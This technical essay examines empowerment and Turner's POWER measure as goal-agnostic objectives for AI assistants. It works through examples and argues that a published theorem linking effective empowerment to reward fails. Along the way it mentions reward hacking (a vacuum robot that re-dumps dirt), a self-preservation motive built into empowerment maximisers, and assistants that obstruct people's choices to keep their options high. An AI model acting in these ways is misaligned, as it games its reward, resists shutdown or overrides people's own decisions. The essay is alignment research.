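# Human empowerment as a stand-in for helpfulness, and its link to the power-seeking theorems

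## What is empowerment, and why use it to help a person whose goals are unknown?

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent (a person, animal or machine) can influence its own future. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, and is usually measured in bits. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general-purpose motive for living things and artificial agents. From about 2016, other researchers began applying it to machines that help people. An assistant often has to act before it knows what a person wants. It can guess and risk being wrong, or it can increase what the person is able to bring about and leave the choice to them. Whether having more options really helps the person depends on how influence is linked to getting what one wants, which is less obvious than it seems.

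### Guessing the goal

Most work on assistants starts from a Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step in a world that responds. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the person is, where the robot is, which doors are open. An *action* is a move available in that state, and state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. What someone wants enters as a *reward function* R, which in the simplest version gives each state a number. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: the model multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the discounted rewards from there on:

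V(s₀) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The optimal value of a state is the reward the best policy would earn starting from it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) interprets this value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R from that state.

An assistant that knew the person's reward function R could learn the policy that earns the most reward. Usually nobody can write R down, and a slightly wrong version can do harm. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

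The established remedy is to infer R from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a record of the person's behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the record is rarely enough to identify the right one. (A function that gives every state the same reward fits any behaviour.) The assumption of optimality also fails when people are trying to help a machine understand them. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, someone teaching a robot to make coffee may stop to show it where the spare supplies are, even though this delays the coffee.

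Their own proposal, which later papers call an assistance game, makes the inference part of a joint task. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, which is determined by a parameter θ. Only the person sees θ, but both start out knowing how likely each value is. The robot updates its beliefs about θ as it watches the person, and the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal information about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses essentially this set-up.

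An example in the 2016 paper shows how much a robot can gain or lose by inferring a person's goals. A person wants paperclips and staples, and the reward is θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples. The robot can make 90 of one item, or 50 of each. If it knows nothing about θ and its average estimate is one half, its best choice is 50 of each, which gives a reward of 50 whatever θ is. If it correctly learns that the person cares only about paperclips, it makes 90 of them and the reward is 90, which is 40 more than it would get by hedging. If it comes to believe this about a person who cares only about staples, the reward is zero, which is 50 less.

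An assistant can infer the wrong goal because its model of how people act is mistaken or because the true goal is missing from its list of candidates, as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"). Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, are more pessimistic, and cite arguments that human goals keep changing and that no amount of observation identifies them.

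### Opening doors instead

Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to reach C. A robot that infers goals watches the person, mistakenly settles on B, and helps with that door. A robot that raises empowerment works out which doors would let the person reach more places. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so neither adds anything. The robot opens B and C, and the person walks through C. Such an assistant is goal-agnostic, meaning it neither knows nor infers the person's goal.

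The same paper describes a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end or move the objects aside. Du and colleagues want it to move the objects, so that the person still acts for themselves. Their case for empowerment is partly about autonomy, and that part would hold even if machines became very good at inferring goals. In their simulations, goal inference did best when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one, and they don't claim that empowerment is always better.

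A goal-agnostic assistant still needs to know things about the person. The door robot had to know that the person would not fit through A. Heitzig and Potham assume that their AI can model how people would behave given each goal they might have, and that it understands how the world moves from state to state. The assistant has to know what people can do instead of what they want. That is often easier to observe, but an assistant can get it wrong too.

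### Influence in bits

To choose between doors this way, the robot needs a number to compare them. Klyubin and colleagues explain that counting the person's available actions doesn't work, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results. They instead treat acting as a kind of signalling. The actions are the message sent, the later state is the message received, and the world in between is the channel, which may be noisy.

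*Mutual information* is the amount that one thing tells, on average, about another. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, and each opens its own door. Anyone who sees the open door knows which button the person pressed. If both presses were equally likely beforehand, that is one bit. If the mechanism opens a door at random, the open door tells nothing, and the mutual information is 0. If it opens the wrong door one time in ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits. In symbols, with A for the action and S for the later state,

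I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits (its entropy) and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Mutual information depends on how often the person presses each button. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence: it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce, so it describes the mechanism and not the presser's habits. Empowerment over n steps is the capacity of the channel from n actions to the state that follows them:

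empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing a₁ … aₙ, of I(a₁ … aₙ; sₙ)

In the 2005 definition, the message received was the reading of the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent could never perceive did not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know about this control. Work on assistance mostly uses the state of the world instead of sensor readings. The 2005 definition also assumed that the agent chose its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Philippe Capdepuy with extending the definition in 2011 to agents that react to what they see along the way.

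In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, empowerment depends only on the number of reachable states. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). H(S) is greatest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely, and for N states it is then log₂ N. One reachable state gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and each further doubling adds a bit. In the four-door example, if we count only the places where the person could end up, there is one place when every door is shut, which gives 0 bits. Opening B makes two places and 1 bit, and opening C as well makes three places and about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D does not change the figure.

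Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculated the empowerment of an agent that moves on an endless grid, where each step takes it to a neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits. Next to a box that will not move, this falls as low as 5.86 bits, because the box cuts off some cells. Next to a box that the agent can push, it rises to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent reaches no more cells than before, but it can now also decide where the box ends up, and that influence counts in full whether or not anyone has a use for it.

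### From the agent's own benefit to someone else's

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a utility function that would help an individual survive, not one for helping others. A single mistake can kill, and evolution gives feedback too rarely to teach every lesson. They noticed that several things creatures strive for give them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Empowerment was meant to capture what these have in common, and they summed up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

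*Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), starts by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without working out how their lives would go with and without one. Empowerment attempts to quantify being prepared, which serves as a proxy for doing well later. It measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent ever does it. An agent with no perceptible influence on the world scores zero, which the paper equates with the agent's death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in reason to stay alive.

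The turn towards other people came in stages, which Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, trace. In 2016 Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton gave a computer-game companion an objective that included the player's empowerment, and in 2017 Salge and Polani made high human empowerment one of three proposed rules for robots. Du and colleagues then added a term for it to an assistant's reward:

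R = R_original + c × (empowerment of the person)

Here R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c sets how much the person's empowerment weighs against them.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help with programming. Its assistant learns to write the longest continuation that another language model rates as sufficiently predictable, and then to stop. The assistant writes the boilerplate, so the person reaches the real decisions sooner.

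### What the person actually does

Capacity is awkward for an assistant to work with, since it refers to the best possible use of one's actions and the assistant sees only the use that people make of them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore drop the maximum. Their *effective empowerment* is the information that a person's actions carry about future states under the way the person and the assistant actually behave:

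effective empowerment = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state in which they take it, and s⁺ is a randomly drawn future state. States closer in time are more likely to be drawn, and for γ = 0.9 the average draw is about ten steps ahead. The sum covers the whole interaction, so an assistant can gain by steering towards situations in which the person will have influence later. For their theoretical results, Myers and colleagues condition on the full history of states and past actions instead of sₜ alone, which makes no difference if the state already records that history.

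A person in a room with a door that she could open but never does has two possible futures, so her empowerment over one step is 1 bit. Her effective empowerment is 0, because her action is certain in advance and the later state gives no information about it. It would be 1 bit if she opened the door half the time, and about 0.47 bits if she opened it one time in ten. An assistant that unlocks a door she doesn't intend to use raises her empowerment, but doesn't change her effective empowerment unless this changes her habits.

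A person who *always* opens the door also scores zero. Information requires variation, and someone who goes straight for one fixed goal in a predictable world provides none. The variation must come from chance in the person's behaviour or from differences in what people want from one occasion to the next. Myers and colleagues use varying goals when they relate their measure to reward. The score then applies to a whole distribution of possible goals, and we can learn little from it about any single person on a single day.

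Neither version of the measure guarantees that people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample to maximising plain empowerment, in which a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One assistant blocks the way to every goal and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment (measured here over the whole history, not just the last state). Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, which makes 13 histories and 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore provide the switches and block every goal.

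Counting only the influence that the person's behaviour generates reverses the ranking. A person who heads directly for one of four equally likely goals produces 2 bits with the assistant that opens the way and none at the switchboard. But another example from the same paper shows that this measure fails too. Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two things, and an interface delivers the right one nine times in ten. The tenth time it delivers neither, and the failure looks the same whichever she wanted. If the interface is then changed so that each attempt that would have succeeded brings about the other thing instead, and she carries on as before, the outcomes still provide 0.9 bits of information about her goal, but she never gets what she wanted. A real user would probably notice and adapt, but the example shows that information measures whether different attempts lead to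 different results, not whether they lead to the right ones.

Empowerment is measured in bits, so the case for an empowering assistant needs an argument that connects it to reward. Du and colleagues rely on the intuition that a more empowered person can more easily reach any goal. Myers and colleagues offer a theorem that depends on assumptions about how goals are distributed and how rationally people pursue them. The claim to examine is that the more empowerment an assistant gives a person, the more reward they can expect, whatever their goal.

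## How much is an extra option worth when the goal is unknown?

To test whether more bits bring more reward, we need to measure the value of options in units of reward. Turner and colleagues developed such a measure, which they call POWER, while studying whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power. They start from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value covers only one goal, so an obvious first attempt is to average it over many goals, but this average needs a few corrections.

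### From optimal value to POWER

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, and V*_R(s) the optimal value of state s when the reward function is R. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R from D of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The first remaining reward is one step away and has weight γ, so dividing by γ restores it to full weight. The weights are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the uncorrected average tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ corrects for this by turning the sum into a weighted average per step. If every state had a reward of 0.7, every state would have a POWER of 0.7, whatever the value of γ.

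Human POWER is the same quantity computed for the person, with the assistant's behaviour treated as part of how the world responds to her. Rearranging the definition gives

average attainable value = average R(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × human POWER(s)

An assistant can't change the reward for the state the person is already in, so its help raises her POWER there if and only if it raises the average value she could attain. She gets that value if she always acts optimally. This link between human POWER and reward is an identity, so it needs no proof.

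The result depends entirely on its assumptions. Optimal action means that, whatever her goal, the person finds the best plan available to her, including the best response to whatever the assistant does. Someone also has to choose D, because the assistant needs to know which goals are possible and how likely each one is, even if it doesn't know this person's goal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving a set of possible goals from what large language models encode about people in general, which would avoid needing data on the individual.

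### Eight doors

Consider a corridor with eight rooms off it. An assistant unlocks k of the doors, and a person then walks into one of the open rooms and stays there. Her empowerment in the corridor is log₂ k bits. Let the reward for each state be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If she chooses optimally, she gets the best of k such numbers. The chance that all of them fall below x is xᵏ, so

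expected best reward = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

She spends every later step in the room she chose, so this is also her POWER in the corridor, at any discount rate. It is 1/2 with one open door and 2/3 with two. Turner and colleagues get the same two numbers in their worked example. They also prove that POWER can't exceed the expected highest reward anywhere in the world. The eight rooms and the corridor make nine states, so the limit here is 9/10. She would reach it with all eight doors open if she could also choose to stay in the corridor.

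If instead exactly one of the eight rooms contains what the person wants, with each room equally likely, and the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, she succeeds with probability k/8 when k doors are open. If the rewards are uniform again but she picks an open room at random, she expects 1/2 however many doors are open, because each room is worth 1/2 on average.

| Open doors | Empowerment | Uniform rewards, best choice | One goal among eight rooms, best choice | Uniform rewards, random choice |
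|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 | 1 | 1/2 |

With uniform rewards and a good chooser, returns diminish quickly. The second door adds 1/6 to the expected reward, and the eighth adds 1/72. Each extra bit doubles the number of doors, and the first three bits add about 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09. One more bit from an assistant would therefore help someone with one open door more than someone with four.

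In the version with a single goal, every door adds the same 1/8. Each bit doubles the number of doors, so each bit is worth more than the last, and the assistant should now prefer to help the person who already has four. Neither distribution favours any particular room, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whom to help, so knowing only that the goal is unknown isn't enough to settle how much options are worth.

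Heitzig and Potham's own measure of human power behaves much like the single-goal version. They treat a goal as a set of states the person might want the world to be in, estimate her chance C of attaining each one (discounted for delay), and define

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain scores log₂ k. At ζ = 1 the sum is simply the average chance of success multiplied by the number of goals. They require ζ to be greater than 1, and argue for 2, because they think reliable options should count for more. At ζ = 2, two goals that each succeed half the time count as half a goal. That is no longer an average over what people might want, since it builds in a judgement about risk. They also add a separate preference for helping the less powerful person when they combine scores across people.

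Whether the rooms' rewards are independent matters as much as the shape of their distribution. Suppose the eight rooms are really one room with three switches on the wall, and the person doesn't care how the switches are set. All eight end states then carry the same reward, and her expected best is 1/2. If an assistant's designers instead give every distinguishable state its own independent reward, they will compute 8/9 and conclude that the switches helped her a great deal. So useless options can inflate POWER, just as they can inflate empowerment, unless the reward distribution reflects what people care about. Turner and colleagues note that the choice of distribution can even give a dead-end state the highest POWER of all, if the distribution is concentrated on that state.

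The identity also applies only to the state where the person chooses. In the corridor with all doors open, her POWER is 8/9. Once she has entered a room for good, it is 1/2, because she has nothing left to choose, even though she probably likes the room a lot. An assistant rewarded for keeping her POWER high at every moment would have a reason to stop her from going in. Myers and colleagues raise this problem for empowerment with the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer options for where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason.

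### People who choose imperfectly

The random chooser shows how much the identity depends on good choices. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment doesn't depend on anyone's policy. Opening seven more doors therefore raises empowerment in the corridor by 3 bits, whoever is standing there.

Effective empowerment is calculated from a person's real behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well that behaviour serves her goals. Someone who picks among k rooms at random produces log₂ k bits, since each action leads to a different room. A perfect chooser whose goals vary from day to day also produces log₂ k bits, because she visits all k rooms equally often. Her expected reward is k/(k + 1), while the random chooser's is 1/2. Any argument from effective empowerment to reward therefore has to assume something about how actions depend on goals.

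Extra options can do harm. Suppose one open room is worth 0.9 to a person, and an assistant unlocks seven more whose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If she chooses optimally, she takes a new room only when it is better, so her expected reward rises to about 0.93. If she picks at random, it falls to 0.55. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, depending on the kind of choice.

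Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition credits agents with abilities they don't have. Some policy leads the reader to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version for imperfect agents. Let pol be a function that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow (informally, the best one it knows about). Then

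POWER_pol(s) = average over R from D of (1 − γ) × V_R(s′), when the agent follows pol

where s′ is the state that follows s. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this equals ordinary POWER.

Their example has five possible end states and a very large number of actions. At the start, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to the fifth. With uniformly distributed rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right. For that agent, the right side effectively offers one outcome, with an average reward of 1/2, so the left is better. An assistant that used ordinary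 human POWER would steer such a person to the right, where they would do worse on average.

The same example suggests that telling the person about her options can also help. From the starting point, she scores 1/2 if she acts at random, 3/4 once she can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once she knows about all five. Learning about the two special actions would therefore raise her POWER without changing the world. Her empowerment would stay the same, because channel capacity already assumes the best possible use of her actions.

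If pol describes a person accurately, raising this version of her POWER raises the average reward she will get, and the optimality assumption is no longer necessary. Instead, the assistant needs a model of what she would do under each possible goal, and that model has to stay accurate after the assistant changes her situation. Heitzig and Potham rely on the same kind of model. They prove that in a one-shot choice, with ζ = 1 and each outcome as a possible goal, a fully rational person's score on their measure is at least as high as her empowerment. The two buttons from earlier open the wrong door one time in ten and give her 0.53 bits of empowerment, while Heitzig and Potham's measure gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85. If she presses buttons at random, she gets the door she wants half the time and their measure falls to 0, but her empowerment stays the same.

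### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In the corridor, empowerment and POWER always rank situations the same way if the chooser is optimal and the rewards are independent and uniform. Turner and colleagues give small examples in which the rankings differ, the first of which concerns the choice of horizon. Empowerment is measured over a fixed number of steps n, and it may not converge as n grows. Suppose four of the eight doors are open, and the person must now return to the corridor after each visit and leave it again on the next step. Her empowerment is 2 bits when n is odd, because she could end up in any of four rooms, and 0 when n is even, because she is always back in the corridor. POWER instead combines all future steps using the discount rate γ. With uniform rewards, it is (4/5 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

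Empowerment and POWER also differ in how they treat what happens along the way. Suppose someone takes one of two training courses and then holds one of two jobs for good. In a rigid world each course leads to its own job, while in a flexible world either course can lead to either job. Her empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both worlds, because she can reach either of two courses after one step and either of two jobs after any larger number of steps. But only the flexible world always lets her pick both her favourite course and her favourite job. At γ = 1/2, where the course and the job carry equal weight, her POWER with uniform rewards is 2/3 in the flexible world and about 0.62 in the rigid one.

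Defenders of empowerment can reply, as Turner and colleagues anticipate, that it should measure the information actions carry about the whole path instead of the final state. This gives 2 bits for the flexible world and 1 bit for the rigid one. But it also counts paths nobody cares about, as the switchboard of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) claims only that POWER "seems better than" empowerment as a measure. That looks right for comparing situations under a known discount rate and a believable distribution of goals. Empowerment, unlike POWER, is still defined without such a distribution.

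The two approaches are related, however. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who can reliably attain her goals must have a certain amount of empowerment. If she usually gets what she wants, an observer can usually work out her goal from what happened, and that information can only have reached the world through her actions. Suppose she has eight equally likely goals that rule each other out, and attains the right one nine times in ten. Fano's inequality, the standard result they use, then implies that her empowerment is at least 2.25 bits. Low empowerment is therefore a warning sign, but high empowerment does not guarantee that she can attain her goals.

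They also simulated random one-step environments, without the useless switches and scrambled controls of their counterexamples, to see how often this matters in practice. Empowerment and goal attainment were correlated, but the state with the highest empowerment was also the best for goal attainment only about half the time.

### Preparing for the worst goal

All the averages above depend on the distribution D. Planning for the worst case is the usual way to avoid choosing one, but it makes options worthless in the corridor, since an adversary can put a reward of 0 in every room. Switching to *regret*, the gap between the best available reward and the reward the agent gets, doesn't help either, because an agent that chooses optimally has no regret. A useful worst-case result requires an agent that loses something by changing course.

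Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent of this kind. It practises in a world before it learns what the reward will be, and then has to adapt. They describe its behaviour by a distribution ρ, the share of discounted time that it spends in each state. After an adversary has picked the reward, the agent moves from ρ to a new distribution ρ*, at a cost of

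(best attainable reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The bracket is the regret. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new behaviour is from the old and is zero if nothing changes. The agent picks the ρ* that minimises the sum of the two terms. The theorem is that if the agent has prepared as well as possible, this minimum under the worst reward function equals the largest possible mutual information between the policy it follows and the states it visits. This is a channel capacity, like empowerment, but the messages are whole policies rather than action sequences. The best preparation is the average behaviour of the mix of policies that achieves this capacity.

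The proof has three steps. First, for a given reward r, the agent minimises its total loss (regret plus a penalty for changing its behaviour) by making each state's share proportional to ρ(s) × e^r(s). Second, Eysenbach and colleagues substitute this back in and find that the adversary maximises the loss by choosing a target behaviour ρ⁺ and setting r(s) = log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), plus any constant. Under this reward the agent adapts all the way to ρ⁺, so no regret remains and the total loss is exactly the penalty for changing behaviour, KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). Third, the best starting point is therefore the one with the smallest distance to its furthest attainable behaviour, and a classic theorem of information theory shows that this smallest distance equals the capacity.

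The theorem identifies the best preparation for a fixed set of options. It has no bearing on whether a larger set would be better, so it is not a worst-case argument for giving people more empowerment. In the corridor, if we count only the time spent in the rooms, the best preparation for k open doors is to be equally ready for each. The worst-case loss, in nats, is then the natural logarithm of k, which is 0 for one door, 0.69 for two, 1.39 for four and 2.08 for eight. The loss rises as the assistant opens doors, and it is zero with one door, however unpleasant the room, because there is nothing to adapt to and nothing to regret.

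Even as a result about preparation, it assumes an idealised learner. The agent adjusts its distribution over states directly, without exploring or working out which actions would produce the change, which Eysenbach and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic. The policies the agent practises also don't cover every goal. Barring special coincidences, an agent that maximises this information learns at most as many distinct policies as there are states, but the number of policies that are best for some reward can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. If the agent only picked its best practised policy, it would fall short on many rewards.

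Myers and colleagues apply this geometry to assistance, where the assistant enlarges the set of futures the person can choose between. In the worst-case theorem, that set is fixed, so their bound on average reward needs a separate proof.

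## What does the theorem linking empowerment to reward prove?

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues offer what they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. According to their Theorem 3.1, for any β > 0 and for γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, summed over the whole interaction and measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). J is the total discounted reward she can expect, averaged over the goals she might have. The coefficient β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718.

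The theorem is wrong as stated. Its inequality fails in tiny worlds that meet all its assumptions, as readers can check by hand. The argument is still worth following, because a sound bound can replace one of its broken steps and the failures show which kind of influence goes together with reward.

### A floor under reward

Multiplying both sides by e/β turns the inequality into a floor:

J ≥ e√E / β

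For a person with β = 10, the floor is about 0.27 if her effective empowerment is 1 nat and about 0.54 if it is 4 nats. Myers and colleagues conclude that over long horizons, effective empowerment is "a meaningful proxy for reward maximization".

Even a correct floor would not show that. Suppose an assistant raises this person's effective empowerment from 1 nat to 4, and her expected reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6. She was above the floor before and she is above it now, so the theorem has no quarrel with either situation. To show that maximising empowerment maximises reward, one would need some guarantee that more of the first brings more of the second. (The identity between human POWER and average attainable value does provide this, but only for someone who chooses optimally.)

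Strangely, the floor also drops as people become more rational, which weakens the guarantee. For 1 nat, the floor is 0.27 at β = 10 and 0.027 at β = 100.

At the other end, the floor becomes impossibly high. Myers and colleagues state that J always lies between 0 and 1, so their inequality also caps effective empowerment at (β/e)² nats. For β = 1, the cap is 0.135 nats, about a fifth of a bit, for the entire interaction. This seems suspiciously low, because a person who picks doors at random has a β of 0, which makes the cap zero, yet her actions still carry plenty of information about where she ends up.

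### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption, which Myers and colleagues call skill coverage, is a uniform prior over rewards. Picture a stick of length 1, cut at random into as many pieces as there are states. The length X(s) of each piece is how much the person cares about that state, and her reward per step is

R(s) = (1 − γ) × (X(s) − 1/|S|)

where |S| is the number of states. Because of the factor 1 − γ, staying in one state for ever earns X(s) − 1/|S| in total, which keeps J below 1. Subtracting 1/|S| makes the average reward zero, so someone who ignores her goal can expect nothing. (The printed formula applies the factor to X(s) only. This would push J far below zero as γ approaches 1, and the text describes a prior with zero mean, so the version above is presumably the intended one.)

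The result depends heavily on this prior, which makes every state somebody's goal and so rules out useless switches by assumption. Without it, the switchboard problem would return for effective empowerment. A Boltzmann-rational person who cares nothing for the seven switches is indifferent between them, so she flips them at random. Over three steps, her flips produce all 9 bits and no reward. Myers and colleagues remark that their argument also works for other priors if the assistant's objective includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But that correction requires the assistant to know what people are likely to want, and empowerment was supposed to remove that requirement.

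The second assumption is ergodicity, which means that under some pair of policies, a randomly drawn future state has a positive chance of being any state. A world that occasionally resets to a random state satisfies this.

Finally, the person is Boltzmann-rational. Let Q(a) be the total reward she can expect after taking action a, given how she and the assistant behave. She picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a)). If she has two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, she takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. The model assumes that she knows what her actions lead to, including how the assistant will respond, and that her mistakes are random.

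### The proof in three lemmas

The proof gets from actions to future states, from there to the reward function, and from the reward function to the amount of reward.

Lemma B.1 covers the first stretch. As γ approaches 1, the randomly drawn future state s⁺ lies further and further ahead. Myers and colleagues argue that in an ergodic world, the effect of any single action wears off by then. Where the person is in the distant future depends on her general way of behaving, which depends on her reward function R. Suppose we see a stranger turn left at a junction and have to guess where she will be in a year. The turn itself no longer matters, but it may be a faint clue to what she likes, and that helps a little. So the action is linked to the distant future only through R. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result, holds that when one thing is linked to another only through a third,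 the two can share no more information than the first shares with the one in the middle. Therefore

I(a; s⁺) ≤ I(a; R)

given everything that has happened so far.

Lemma B.2 concerns how predictable a Boltzmann-rational choice can be. If there are k options, all with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the choice is at least

ln k − (β/e)²

The maximum entropy is ln k, reached when all k options are equally likely. With two options and β = 1, the lemma implies an entropy of at least 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The true minimum is 0.58 nats.

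Lemma B.3 combines this with the definition of mutual information, I(R; a) = H(a) − H(a | R). The first term is at most ln k. By Lemma B.2, the second is at least ln k − (β/e)², so I(R; a) is at most (β/e)². This doesn't mention reward yet. Myers and colleagues bring it in by tightening the bound to

I(R; a) ≤ ((β/e) × (expected Q of her action − expected Q of a random action))²

and then dropping the random action, which leaves (β/e)² times the square of her expected Q.

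The proof finishes by using the chain rule of information to add up the contributions of successive actions, replacing the expected Q with J, and taking the square root.

### Two rooms, for ever

Consider a corridor with two doors. The person makes one choice, enters room A or room B, and never leaves. Let β = 1.

Averaged over her possible goals, she is equally likely to choose either room, because the prior treats the rooms alike. The later state shows which room she chose. For γ near 1, her first action therefore carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about the future, and later actions carry none. The left side of the inequality is √0.69 ≈ 0.83, but the right side, J/e, is at most 1/e ≈ 0.37 because J is at most 1, so the inequality fails.

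With β = 1 and values that differ by at most 1, she never chooses either room with a probability above 73%. Her choice therefore has an entropy of at least 0.58 nats, the square root of which is 0.76, even for a single fixed goal, so averaging over goals is not the cause.

The ergodicity condition as printed doesn't exclude this world either. From the corridor, a randomly drawn state could be the corridor itself (if the draw can land on step 0), room A or room B. If step 0 doesn't count, making each attempt to enter a room fail 1% of the time, leaving her where she is, gives all three states a positive chance. This change lowers the empowerment only to about 0.67 nats, which has a square root of 0.82.

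J is far below 1. Write d for X(A) − X(B), the difference between what the two rooms are worth to her. Compared with tossing a coin, she gains d × (probability of A − 1/2), which is roughly d²/4 at β = 1. When a stick is cut at random into three pieces, the average of d² is 1/6, so J is about 1/24, or 0.04. The theorem would require J to be at least 2.26. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

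| β | Reward she can expect (J) | Floor according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

In this world the inequality holds once β reaches about 14, but only because the lower bound has fallen far enough. As she gets better at choosing, her reward rises and the bound falls. Larger worlds need a much higher β. With a thousand states, the longest piece of the stick has an average length of about 0.0075, so nobody can expect a J above that, and the inequality would need a β of more than 400 to hold for even one nat of effective empowerment.

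The mistake is in Lemma B.1. This world never forgets: the person is in room A a thousand steps later because she walked into it, whatever her choice revealed about her tastes. Her action carries only about 0.02 nats about her reward function, compared with the 0.69 it carries about the future. The decomposition in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explains the difference. They split the information that actions carry about what happens into two parts:

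influence = information about the goal + goal-blind influence

Goal-blind influence is the effect of any randomness that remains in the person's actions once the goal is known. Here it accounts for about 0.67 of the 0.69 nats. The lemma requires it to vanish, so if the person chooses with some randomness, the consequences of single actions must fade. The consequences of choosing a career or having a child don't fade like this, and people might especially want an assistant to leave their options open in such decisions.

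### Rooms she can leave

A defender of the theorem could read ergodicity more strictly, as requiring that the effects of past states and actions disappear over time. The simplest such world has two rooms and no corridor, and at each step the person chooses which room to be in next, so nothing she does now limits her later choices.

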